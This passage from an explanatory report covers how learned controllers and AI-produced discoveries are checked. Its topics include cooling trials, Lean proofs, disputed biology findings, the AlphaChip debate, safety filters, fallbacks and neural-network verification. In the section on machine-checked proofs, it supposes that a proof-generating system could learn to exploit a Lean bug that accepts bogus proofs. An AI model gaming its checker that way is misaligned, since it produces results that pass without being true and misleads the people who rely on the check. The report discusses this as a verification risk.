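The two cooling trials mentioned earlier, published in 2022 with energy savings of 9% and 13%, are good examples of careful live comparisons. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learned controller chose temperature and flow settings and which equipment to run. The baseline was a rule-based controller from Trane, a maker of building-control systems. Because this controller had been tuned before the trial, Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant.

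Weather and the number of people in a building affect energy use far more than a 10% improvement in control does. The team dealt with this in three ways:

- The two controllers took turns, one day each, for three months, so both ran in similar weather and on every day of the week.
- The analysis left out the first two hours after each change, when the plant was still affected by the previous controller.
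- The team compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, then averaged the differences according to how often those conditions occurred.

The three-day trial of the Darmstadt heating network had no such protection, and its two controllers started from different conditions. The cooling policy also had to keep temperatures and flows within limits, and it did so about as often as the rule-based controller.

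The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment ran near full capacity and left little to optimise. Each trial took place between seasons, so the savings over a full year could differ. Savings also grew during the trial, possibly because the policy learned from more data, engineers fixed software faults or the weather became more favourable. The trial was too short to separate these causes.

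The system retrained every day on the latest data, so the trial measured the savings from a learning system and the engineers who maintained it, not from one fixed policy. That combination is what a building owner would be buying. But because the policy changed daily, a bound like $3/n$ would not apply to the next day's policy. Rawat's 2026 survey still treats the cooling evidence as two field experiments and not as a lasting rollout.

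## Confirming designs and discoveries independently

Engineers judge a controller by how often it fails over many runs. A design or a discovery is a single object or claim, so other people can examine it directly. How much they learn depends on the kind of check:

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true | Whether it matches the intended question, and whether it is new |
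| Running a program on unseen cases | The program works on cases like those tested | Other cases, and anything the test leaves out |
| Physical experiment | An effect occurred under the conditions tested | Its cause, its purpose and other conditions |
| Replication by others | The result does not depend on one team's choices or equipment | Errors that both teams share |
| Review by experts or a model | The reviewers found no serious fault | Whether they missed one |

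*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, uses a similar order, with formal proof checkers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and a model's opinion near the bottom. The order is only a rough guide, because a good experiment can be worth more to an engineer than a proof about an oversimplified model.

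### Proofs that a computer can check

The fast Fourier transform, the standard method for breaking a signal down into frequencies, takes about $n \log n$ operations for $n$ data points. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Andreas Maier (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations are enough and that no method can use fewer. The result has a machine-checked proof in Lean and holds in the standard linear-circuit model, which counts only linear operations. For a million data points, the factor multiplying $n$ falls from about 20 to about 4.5, but the theorem ignores constant factors, so it does not show whether the new method would be faster on a real computer.

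Anyone with the proof files can rerun the checker, so accepting a machine-checked theorem requires trusting Lean but not the people or company behind the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem only a few lines long. Anthropic's full formal proof has 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and a patch is now available. A mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a system trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts could learn to exploit it. Rerunning older proofs on a patched version is an easy precaution.

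Formal proofs used to take so much work that few new results had one. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) notes that when OpenAI settled a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, it published a Lean proof alongside the ordinary one. A month earlier, the company had released Lean proofs for ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports. Each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, but Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried at that price without success. The number of attempts matters for judging the model's ability, but it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true. In a search over noisy scores, it would also affect how reliable the results are.

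A proof can be correct without being original. Scientific American reported that the key step in one proof by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reported that there were rumours about where the fluid-flow proof came from and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Experts still have to work out what a proof means after it has been checked. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that goes beyond a theorem Yuen published in 2016. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it.

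### What an experiment can establish

In November 2026, Anthropic reported laboratory results on *vaults*, which are hollow protein shells. Animal and plant cells contain thousands of them. Biologists discovered vaults in 1986 and still do not know what they do. Anthropic's model Claude searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found possible relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, in archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and in viruses that infect bacteria. It then helped to choose 44 genes for testing in *E. coli*, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). The researchers were able to purify proteins from 15 of these genes, and electron microscopy confirmed that seven of the 15 formed vault-like particles.

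The seven successes are direct evidence that such proteins can assemble into vaults. Of the 37 genes that failed, eight produced proteins that did not assemble. The other 29 produced nothing the team could purify, so whether their proteins can form vaults remains untested. The experiment also does not show whether the original organisms build vaults in nature, or what they would use them for.

Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, found the search result unsurprising because earlier work had already pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and their viruses. He thought the real advance was the experimental evidence that the particles form, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently become an adviser to the project, found it hard to say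 how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's resources.

### The verification gap

Ding and colleagues use the term *verification gap* for the difference between what research agents can produce and what anyone can check. They screened 125 candidate works and examined 24 working systems in detail, most of which do computational research on AI itself. Developers released the code for 83% of these systems. Only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had any reported method for checking that a result was new.

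An outsider who has only the code and gets a different result cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from an error or from chance. The percentages are approximate because they are based on only 24 systems, and a second assessor agreed less often on the novelty checks than on the released files.

Nine of the 24 systems ran in a closed loop, using the results of one experiment to choose the next. In seven of them, the check inside the loop was only a mechanical rerun, and in another, the developers claimed a validation that no outsider had confirmed. Only the ninth, CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, had external validation. Some older systems also kept better records. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, recorded its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, so outsiders could trace each claim.

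Developers often rely on a language model's opinion when no stronger check is available. In tests of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work.

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter review for problems whose outcome may take months or years to emerge. Their evaluator reads a record of what the system did and scores it on six points, including whether the system corrected its errors, considered alternatives and supported its claims with evidence. To keep the review fair, they hide the final outcome, the system's identity and its private reasoning from the evaluator. A high score is evidence of careful work, which can still reach a wrong conclusion.

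### An enzyme system with a disputed origin

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), published on 23 September, reports an early result from the same laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that in 21 hours they picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a long row of repeated DNA units beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in large viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system on which today's gene-editing tools are based.

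Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues show in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an infecting virus makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate pieces. This suggests that the RNAs have a function, but nobody knew what it was in early October, and Anthropic's page still described it as unknown after an update on 28 October. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, researchers have yet to test whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses these RNAs and what the virus gains from the system.

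A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system, including such an enzyme in one virus and an adjacent stretch of DNA that does not code for a protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene and propose that all three parts form a family of systems.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. Mestre says he first came across these enzymes in 2022 and that his team had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The team had not published the work, but Mestre had shared drafts of a paper and of his dissertation with Claude. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, reports that the newspaper reviewed messages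 and figures that appear to document this work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others in the field had known about the systems for years.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that its biologists had no access to users' conversations, and that Claude was not trained on them. Yoon and colleagues add that the session records show Claude finding the repeats by examining the DNA directly. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN article carried by Scripps News, he suggests that information from his work may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

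Part of the dispute is over what counts as new. Anthropic's statement is about earlier publications and Mestre's is about earlier knowledge, so both may be right. Two other questions are factual: whether Mestre's drafts influenced the model, and how much the biologists steered the search. The exact prompts, complete session records and details of the training data would help to answer them, but Anthropic's report did not include the prompts.

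The dispute casts little doubt on the repeats themselves. If Mestre's account is right, two groups have found the same pattern, which makes it more credible. But the evidence is not fully independent, because both groups analysed the same 2022 measurements of viral RNA.

Mestre made a similar complaint about the vaults. He said he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble. Anthropic again denied that his work had influenced its own.

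### Google's chip-placement claim

The dispute over chip placement has lasted longer and has produced far more data. A chip contains large blocks called *macros*, such as memory arrays, whose positions affect its speed, power use and size. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning policy could lay out a chip in under six hours and match or beat human experts on every key measure. Google now calls the method AlphaChip.

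The policy places the macros on a grid one at a time. A conventional program then positions groups of smaller components, and the policy receives the negative of a *proxy cost* as its reward. In the tests described below, the proxy cost was

$$\text{cost} = L + 0.5\,D + 0.5\,C$$

where $L$ measures wire length, $D$ how densely the components are packed and $C$ how congested the wiring would be. Engineers learn how good a layout really is only later, after commercial software has placed every component and routed the wires.

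Google released code in January 2022, but provided the proxy cost calculation and one placement step only as a compiled program, so outsiders had to reconstruct them. That year, another study at Google claimed that *simulated annealing* did better than AlphaChip. This much older method makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse layout, but less often as the search goes on. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested the released code and also found that annealing did better, as did human experts.

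In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for the team behind AlphaChip. They said the 2023 test had not run the method as described in *Nature*, and pointed to AlphaChip's use in chips across Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also criticised an analysis of the dispute by Igor Markov, who had not disclosed that he co-authored one of the papers it assessed.

The San Diego group then repeated its test with changes that answered most of the objections. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, since revised to cover developments up to November 2025, describe the new set-up:

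| Google's objection to the 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|
| No pre-training on other chip designs | Used Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 blocks from its AI chips |
| One-twentieth of the processes collecting experience (26, not 512) | 256 processes |
| Half the graphics chips (8, not 16) | Still 8, with the same batch size as Google |
| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 rounds instead of 200, with repeat runs after failures |
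| Unrepresentative, older chip technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, including one from Google |

### What the updated test found

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods on three designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wiring in seven, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. A commercial tool from Cadence produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine. The table gives the results for BlackParrot, a processor with four cores, in one of the technologies. Lower is better in every column:

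| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Total timing shortfall (ns) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11 hours |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | Under 12 hours |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Cheng and colleagues examined this mismatch in 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller design. Their rank correlations imply that, in a pair of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter final wiring about 70% of the time but better overall timing only about 55% of the time. All 30 layouts had a fairly low proxy cost, so the score may still be useful for rejecting very bad layouts.

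AlphaChip's results also varied more than those of annealing. On the smaller design, nine AlphaChip runs trained from scratch averaged a timing shortfall of 160 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 88, while ten annealing runs averaged 94, with a standard deviation of 33. Training could succeed in one run and fail in another with the same settings, seed and machine.

On the largest design, AlphaChip did have a lower proxy cost than annealing in all three technologies, but the commercial tool still produced shorter wiring and better timing.

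### Which disagreements are about facts

Everyone agrees that the 2023 test left out pre-training. Cheng and colleagues say that Google had not yet released the scripts for it, and that Google had reported in its own documentation that training from scratch gave results as good as those with pre-training.

Cheng and colleagues used less hardware than Google, but they cite earlier statements by Google researchers that more collection processes speed up training without changing the quality of the result. On Google's own test design, the pre-trained run by Cheng's team reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 calculated from Google's published figures. This is strong evidence that they ran the method properly, at least on that design.

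Other disagreements are about what makes a test fair. Google's current code can use DREAMPlace, a conventional placement program, for part of the work. Cheng and colleagues turned this option off to test the original claim about reinforcement learning. This suits that purpose, but a chip company would want to test the best version available. Cheng and colleagues also improved the annealing baseline by periodically copying the best layouts to all the parallel searches, a technique from 1994. This is a reasonable way to find out what older methods can do, but it compares AlphaChip with a stronger baseline than the one in the *Nature* paper.

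How much computing effort should count is also a matter of judgement. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the BlackParrot layout cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing. A company designing an expensive chip would pay the difference for a better layout, so the cost counts against AlphaChip mainly because its layouts were usually no better.

The most important factual question, how AlphaChip compares with strong conventional tools on Google's own chips, remains open. Google's use of AlphaChip shows that engineers found its layouts good enough to build, but only a comparison on the same blocks could show that they were better than those from conventional tools. As of November 2025, neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully available, according to Cheng and colleagues.

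Later work has not settled the matter. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to guide chip placement, and tests one version on contest designs from 2004 and 2005 and on a more recent open processor. Both Google's researchers and the San Diego group have criticised reliance on designs as old as the contest ones. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says that AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its trials and argues for learning the reward from human experts' layouts. The evidence on the public designs now favours the critics, who have released their test cases and scripts, but outsiders can't tell who is right about Google's internal designs.

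### Materials from an automated laboratory

An automated laboratory can make a substance and still misidentify it. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes and heats powders, then identifies the products from how they scatter X-rays. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds, most of them predicted by computer. Ding and colleagues cite the dispute that followed as an example of how such a success depends on identifying the products reliably.

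Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assigned each element its own position. The two arrangements can scatter X-rays very similarly, so an automatic analysis that considers only the predicted one may report a good match.

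Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the data better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. A robot that makes many powders without help is a real engineering achievement even if none of the powders is new, but that does not address the criticism. More precise measurements could often settle whether a particular sample has the predicted structure.

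### What outsiders need, and what checking costs

To check a formal proof, an outsider needs the statement, the proof files and the version of the checker. Checking a generated program also requires the evaluator, the test cases and the baselines. A claim about a learning method, such as AlphaChip, also requires the trained model, the training data and settings, the amount of computing, and the results of every run, including those that failed. For a laboratory discovery, outsiders need the raw measurements, an account of how the researchers selected candidates and, ideally, some of the sample. If the researchers also claim that an AI system made the discovery on its own, outsiders need the prompts, the dated session records and a list of the points where people stepped in.

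Even with everything released, someone has to pay for the check. At the prices above, the nine repeated AlphaChip runs on one small design would cost about $11,000, and a laboratory experiment also uses materials, instruments and skilled staff. These costs rise with the number of proposals. Suppose that 1% of an AI system's proposals are right, and that a computer screen passes 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones:

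| Proposals | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 495 | 585 |

About 85% of the experiments test wrong proposals in both cases, but 10,000 proposals require ten times the laboratory capacity. A laboratory that can run only 60 experiments would leave most of the right proposals untested. A screen that passed only 0.5% of the wrong proposals would reduce the 585 experiments to about 140, so improving the screen may be more useful than generating more proposals. Experts also have to search the literature and ask colleagues whether a result is already known, because a database search is not enough to find unpublished work like Mestre's.

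AI can make some of this work faster. In the vault project, Claude helped shorten purification from three days to 90 minutes, and it built a structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. Some of its other suggestions led to useless experiments. Finding out what vaults do may take much longer, because disabling the gene for the main vault protein in mice causes no obvious health problems, which leaves biologists with few clues.

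## Limits, fallbacks and proofs that contain a learned controller

Testing cannot rule out rare failures, so engineers usually put other components between a learned policy and the hardware. These can restrict or replace the policy's commands, or shut the machine down. Most are much simpler than the policy, so they are easier to understand and test.

### Bounds and masks

The simplest protection is a bound on each command. If a policy commands 12 MW of heating and the bound is 10 MW, the machine receives 10 MW. Bounds need no model of the plant, but they are the same in every situation. A bound that allows a valve opening suitable for an empty tank also allows it when the tank is full, and the tank can overflow.

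When a policy chooses from a list of actions, a *mask* removes the forbidden ones and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The mask can change with the situation. Suppose a policy gives a 50% chance to switching a boiler off, 30% to running it low and 20% to running it high. If the boiler has just started and must keep running, the mask removes "off" and the other two probabilities become 60% and 40%.

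Many learned controllers rely only on penalties in the reward to enforce operating limits. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a policy to run industrial air compressors. Manufacturers limit how often some compressors may switch on and off per hour, and the reward included a penalty for exceeding that limit. The policy stayed within its limits in the team's tests and used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. But a penalty only discourages extra switching, whereas a mask could prevent it by removing the switching action once a compressor reached its limit. The mask would need an exception for emergencies, because it might otherwise block the one compressor that could stop the pressure from collapsing.

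### Limits on average and at every step

The constrained training described earlier keeps the average cost of violations within a limit, so individual runs can still exceed it. Bloor and colleagues also describe a *chance constraint*, which requires the system to stay within its limits at each step with at least a given probability. A controller that acts once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day, so with a required probability of 99.9% it could break the limit about 1.4 times a day on average and still comply.

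*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest requirement, that the system must never enter a failure state. No controller can meet this under unlimited disturbances, so the requirement applies only within stated conditions, such as a maximum wind speed. To meet it, engineers use a *safety filter*, which checks every proposed action and changes the unsafe ones.

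### A barrier for the water tank

One way to build a filter is with a *control barrier function*. The engineer chooses a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then accepts an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The value of $h$ may fall quickly far from the limit, where it is large, but may not fall at the limit, where it is zero.

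Suppose the water in a tank must stay below 120 cm. The natural choice is $h = 120 - x$, the room left above the water. The inflow $u$ raises the level by up to 10 cm per minute, and the outlet lowers it by 2 cm per minute. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per minute, the condition becomes

$$u \le 2 + 0.1\,(120 - x)$$

If the policy always asks for an inflow of 5 cm per minute, the filter responds as follows:

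| Water level | Highest inflow allowed | Inflow after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 6 cm/min | 5 cm/min |
| 110 cm | 3 cm/min | 3 cm/min |
| 120 cm | 2 cm/min | 2 cm/min |

At 110 cm, the policy's own action would overflow the tank in just over three minutes. With the filter, the remaining space halves about every seven minutes and never reaches zero. With a larger $\alpha$, the policy could fill the tank faster and the filter would intervene later.

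With several actions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted combination closest to the one proposed. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge is to find a valid barrier function when the actions are limited. For example, $120 - x$ no longer works if the valve feeds an upper tank that drains into a lower tank, whose level we need to limit. The lower tank could be at 115 cm with 30 cm of water still to come, and closing the valve would not keep it below 120 cm. If the tanks are equally wide, subtracting both water levels from 120 is a safe choice.

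The filter also depends on its model of the plant. If dirt in the outlet halves the outflow to 1 cm per minute, the filter still uses 2, and the water can rise to 130 cm. An engineer could set the modelled outflow to zero, which is safe however blocked the outlet is. But when the outlet is clear, that filter would stop the policy from holding the level above 100 cm and so would waste a sixth of the tank's usable height.

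Sometimes no available action meets every condition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns of this problem and of systems getting stuck near a boundary. Engineers can let the filter break a condition, but this turns the limit back into a penalty on violations.

Some filters work without a barrier function. A predictive filter simulates the consequences of an action before allowing it. A reachability filter calculates in advance the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe. This calculation is difficult for systems with many variables. According to Oh and colleagues, neural networks can approximate the set for larger systems, but an approximation can be wrong about whether a state is safe.

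### Switching to a fallback in time

A *fallback controller* takes over completely from the policy, whereas a filter may change an action only slightly. The fallback is usually less efficient than the policy, but engineers know how it behaves. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual rule, in which the policy keeps control as long as its next action leads to a state from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

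The switch therefore has to come before the system reaches its limit. Suppose the tank's valve takes two minutes to close at a steady rate. If the valve starts fully open and the outlet is blocked, the water rises another 10 cm while the valve closes, so the fallback must start closing it by the time the level reaches 110 cm. If the program checks the level only every 30 seconds, the water can rise another 5 cm between checks, so the threshold has to be 105 cm.

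Conventional systems use the same kind of margin. In a water-treatment testbed described in *HyPLC* (2019), the levels that trigger the valves lie inside the true safety limits. *Liquid Handling of the JUNO Experiment* (2025) describes a larger margin, used while filling a neutrino detector. Engineers had to keep the liquid levels in two vessels close together to avoid stressing the acrylic. If the difference exceeded a quarter of the design limit, the system stopped filling the fuller vessel and sent all the liquid to the other one until the difference was safe again.

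A fallback also needs enough control to recover. The most cautious policy in the DIII-D tearing experiment had no control left because the heating power was already at its lower limit.

### Separate alarms and shutdown systems

A software fallback can fail along with the policy if both rely on the same faulty sensor or computer. Engineers therefore add alarms and shutdown systems with their own sensors and wiring. *Design, construction, and initial operation of a 30-ton Water-based Liquid scintillator detector* (2026) describes an example at Brookhaven National Laboratory, though the detector has no learned controller. Float switches at the top of each tank send a signal both to the control computer and directly to a safety circuit. A separate sensor detects leaks, and a battery closes the control valves in an emergency or a power cut.

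A learned controller could use the same arrangement, provided the policy cannot change the shutdown settings. Closing the valves makes a tank safe, but many machines have no simple safe state. A drone falls if its motors stop, and suddenly shutting off a tokamak's plasma control may cause the disruption the shutdown was meant to prevent.

### PACMAN on the DIII-D tokamak

Several of these protections work together in PACMAN, a framework for running machine-learning models on DIII-D. Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe four blocks that run in order:

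1. The input block collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors. For instance, a temperature must be above zero and the data must be recent.
2. The model block runs the learned models. A model does not run if essential data are missing.
3. The controller block turns the results into commands. A controller that depends on faulty data or a failed model issues no command.
4. The output block looks for conflicts, applies a minimum and maximum to each command, and sends it on.

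PACMAN is the highest of three levels of command. It may request a total beam power, which a program at the middle level converts into a pattern of switching beams on and off, but that program can reject requests that exceed the program's limits. The lowest level calculates the hardware commands, such as the voltage for a power supply. Many of PACMAN's limits repeat ones at the lower levels, so a mistake in one place won't necessarily reach the machine.

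The whole cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). This is fast enough for many instabilities, but Rothstein and colleagues say it is unsuitable for the vertical instability, which can end a discharge in less than a millisecond. They describe five experiments, only one of which used reinforcement learning:

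| Task | Learned part | How the command was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Control plasma pressure and create an insulating layer inside the plasma | Reinforcement learning policy | The policy set the heating powers |
| Avoid tearing | Model that predicts tearing | Simple thresholds redirected microwave beams |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Model that predicts bursts | A separate program outside PACMAN decided what to do |
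| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Model that detects the waves | A proportional controller adjusted beam power |
| Control density and rotation | Model of the plasma's behaviour | Model predictive control |

The reinforcement learning policy was trained in a simulator and ran on a 50-millisecond cycle. One network selected which of three others would set the heating, based on the insulating layer, or internal transport barrier. In the tearing experiment, engineers could read the decision rule directly. When the predicted probability of tearing rose above 10%, the first microwave source changed its target, and above 20% the second did too. The model could give about 200 milliseconds of warning, according to *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026).

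The experiments show that very different controllers can share the same checks, which also saves work. gHale reports that installing the first model took months, while the second took a couple of days. PACMAN limits the commands, but the plasma can still become unstable when every command is within its limits. The experiments do not measure how many dangerous commands the checks would catch.

PACMAN's response to a fault is also basic. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive and warn that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that a future version could instead shut the plasma down in a controlled way.

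### Safety during training and in use

Engineers can add a safety filter after training if the policy trains in a simulator, but a policy that trains on a real machine needs the filter from the first step. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that a filter can eliminate violations during training, which would let policies learn directly on physical systems.

Training a policy with its safety filter can also improve how the two work together. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions when the filter is added. The filter then has to keep correcting them, which may make the machine swing back and forth (*chattering*). *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trained robot policies with the same filter they would later use, so they could learn strategies that avoided unnecessary corrections. That filter was itself learned, however, so its estimate of what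 is safe could also be wrong.

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not reduce performance, though engineers often assume it does. An ideal filter intervenes only when an action would make it impossible to guarantee safety. Under the proof's assumptions, the best policy trained and used with such a filter performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy. In simulated tests, policies trained with a filter broke no limits during training and performed at least as well as those trained without one. Real filters are usually more cautious than the ideal, as in the tank with no assumed outflow, so they may still reduce performance.

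A filter can also make it harder for a policy to learn from mistakes. At 110 cm, the tank's filter reduces requests for 4, 6 and 10 cm per minute to the same 3 cm per minute. All three earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the request for 4, which was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which here is 1, 3 or 7 cm per minute. The paper cites earlier work in which policies trained this way often did better than those trained with a fixed penalty or none.

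The policy may also come to rely on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies in simulation, some without a filter and the rest with one of several types, and tested them with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. This is compatible with the proof by Oh and colleagues, which applies only while the filter is on. A policy that performs very well with its filter can still be dangerous if the filter fails. Engineers can check for this in a simulator by switching the filter off, and on the real machine they can record how often the filter intervenes.

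Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some had given the safe method easier starting conditions or more tuning. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared, which is a reason to be careful with published comparisons.

### Proving properties of a neural network

*Formal verification* tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a given range. For the tank, the requirement might be that the valve is less than 20% open whenever the measured level is between 110 and 120 cm. The verifier either proves this, finds a level at which it is false, or runs out of time.

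Many verifiers calculate a range for each neuron's output and pass these ranges from layer to layer. The final range always contains the true output but can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both output $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half separately narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5. The best tools calculate tighter ranges and split only where necessary, but a difficult problem can still require too many pieces.

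An annual competition tracks what these tools can do. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied enormously in size:

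| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone is stable within a given region |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays within its limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable in specified situations |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to that of a simpler model |
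| Image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small changes to an image do not change its label |

The largest figure, for an image classifier from a 2022 set of problems, is a poor guide to what is possible in control, because each proof covers only small changes to one picture. The safety certificates have to hold for every state in a bounded region, and those networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, compared with 266,000 for the policy that controlled the TCV tokamak.

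To show that a tank will not overflow, a proof must include a model of the plant as well as the controller. Showing that the valve will be nearly closed is not enough. In the drone problem, a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion replaces the exact equations. In the taxiing problem, another network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The proof covers only images that this network can generate, so it may not apply to a taxiway covered in snow.

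A machine can fail despite a correct safety proof if the plant model is wrong. A proof that the tank is safe with an outflow of 2 cm per minute does not apply when dirt reduces the outflow to 1 cm per minute. Engineers can prove safety for a range of outflows, but they have to choose the range. They can also measure the outflow during operation and, if it approaches the edge of that range, switch to a fallback early enough for the fallback to work.

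The verifier may also contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and the worst tool made 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The second-placed tool made none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that another program can check.

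Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, so an output proven to be just within a limit may actually fall outside it. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the machine needs.

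## How operators and scientists supervise these systems

Filters, fallbacks and shutdown systems act without waiting for anyone, but people still decide what a learned controller should aim for, when it may run and when to switch it off. How much they can change once it is running depends on how fast it acts:

| Form of supervision | What a person can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Any action, before it takes effect | A power-grid dispatcher who checks the network every 5 minutes |
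| Watching and intervening | Later actions, by overriding or stopping the controller | A distillation column whose valves once needed adjusting every 15 minutes |
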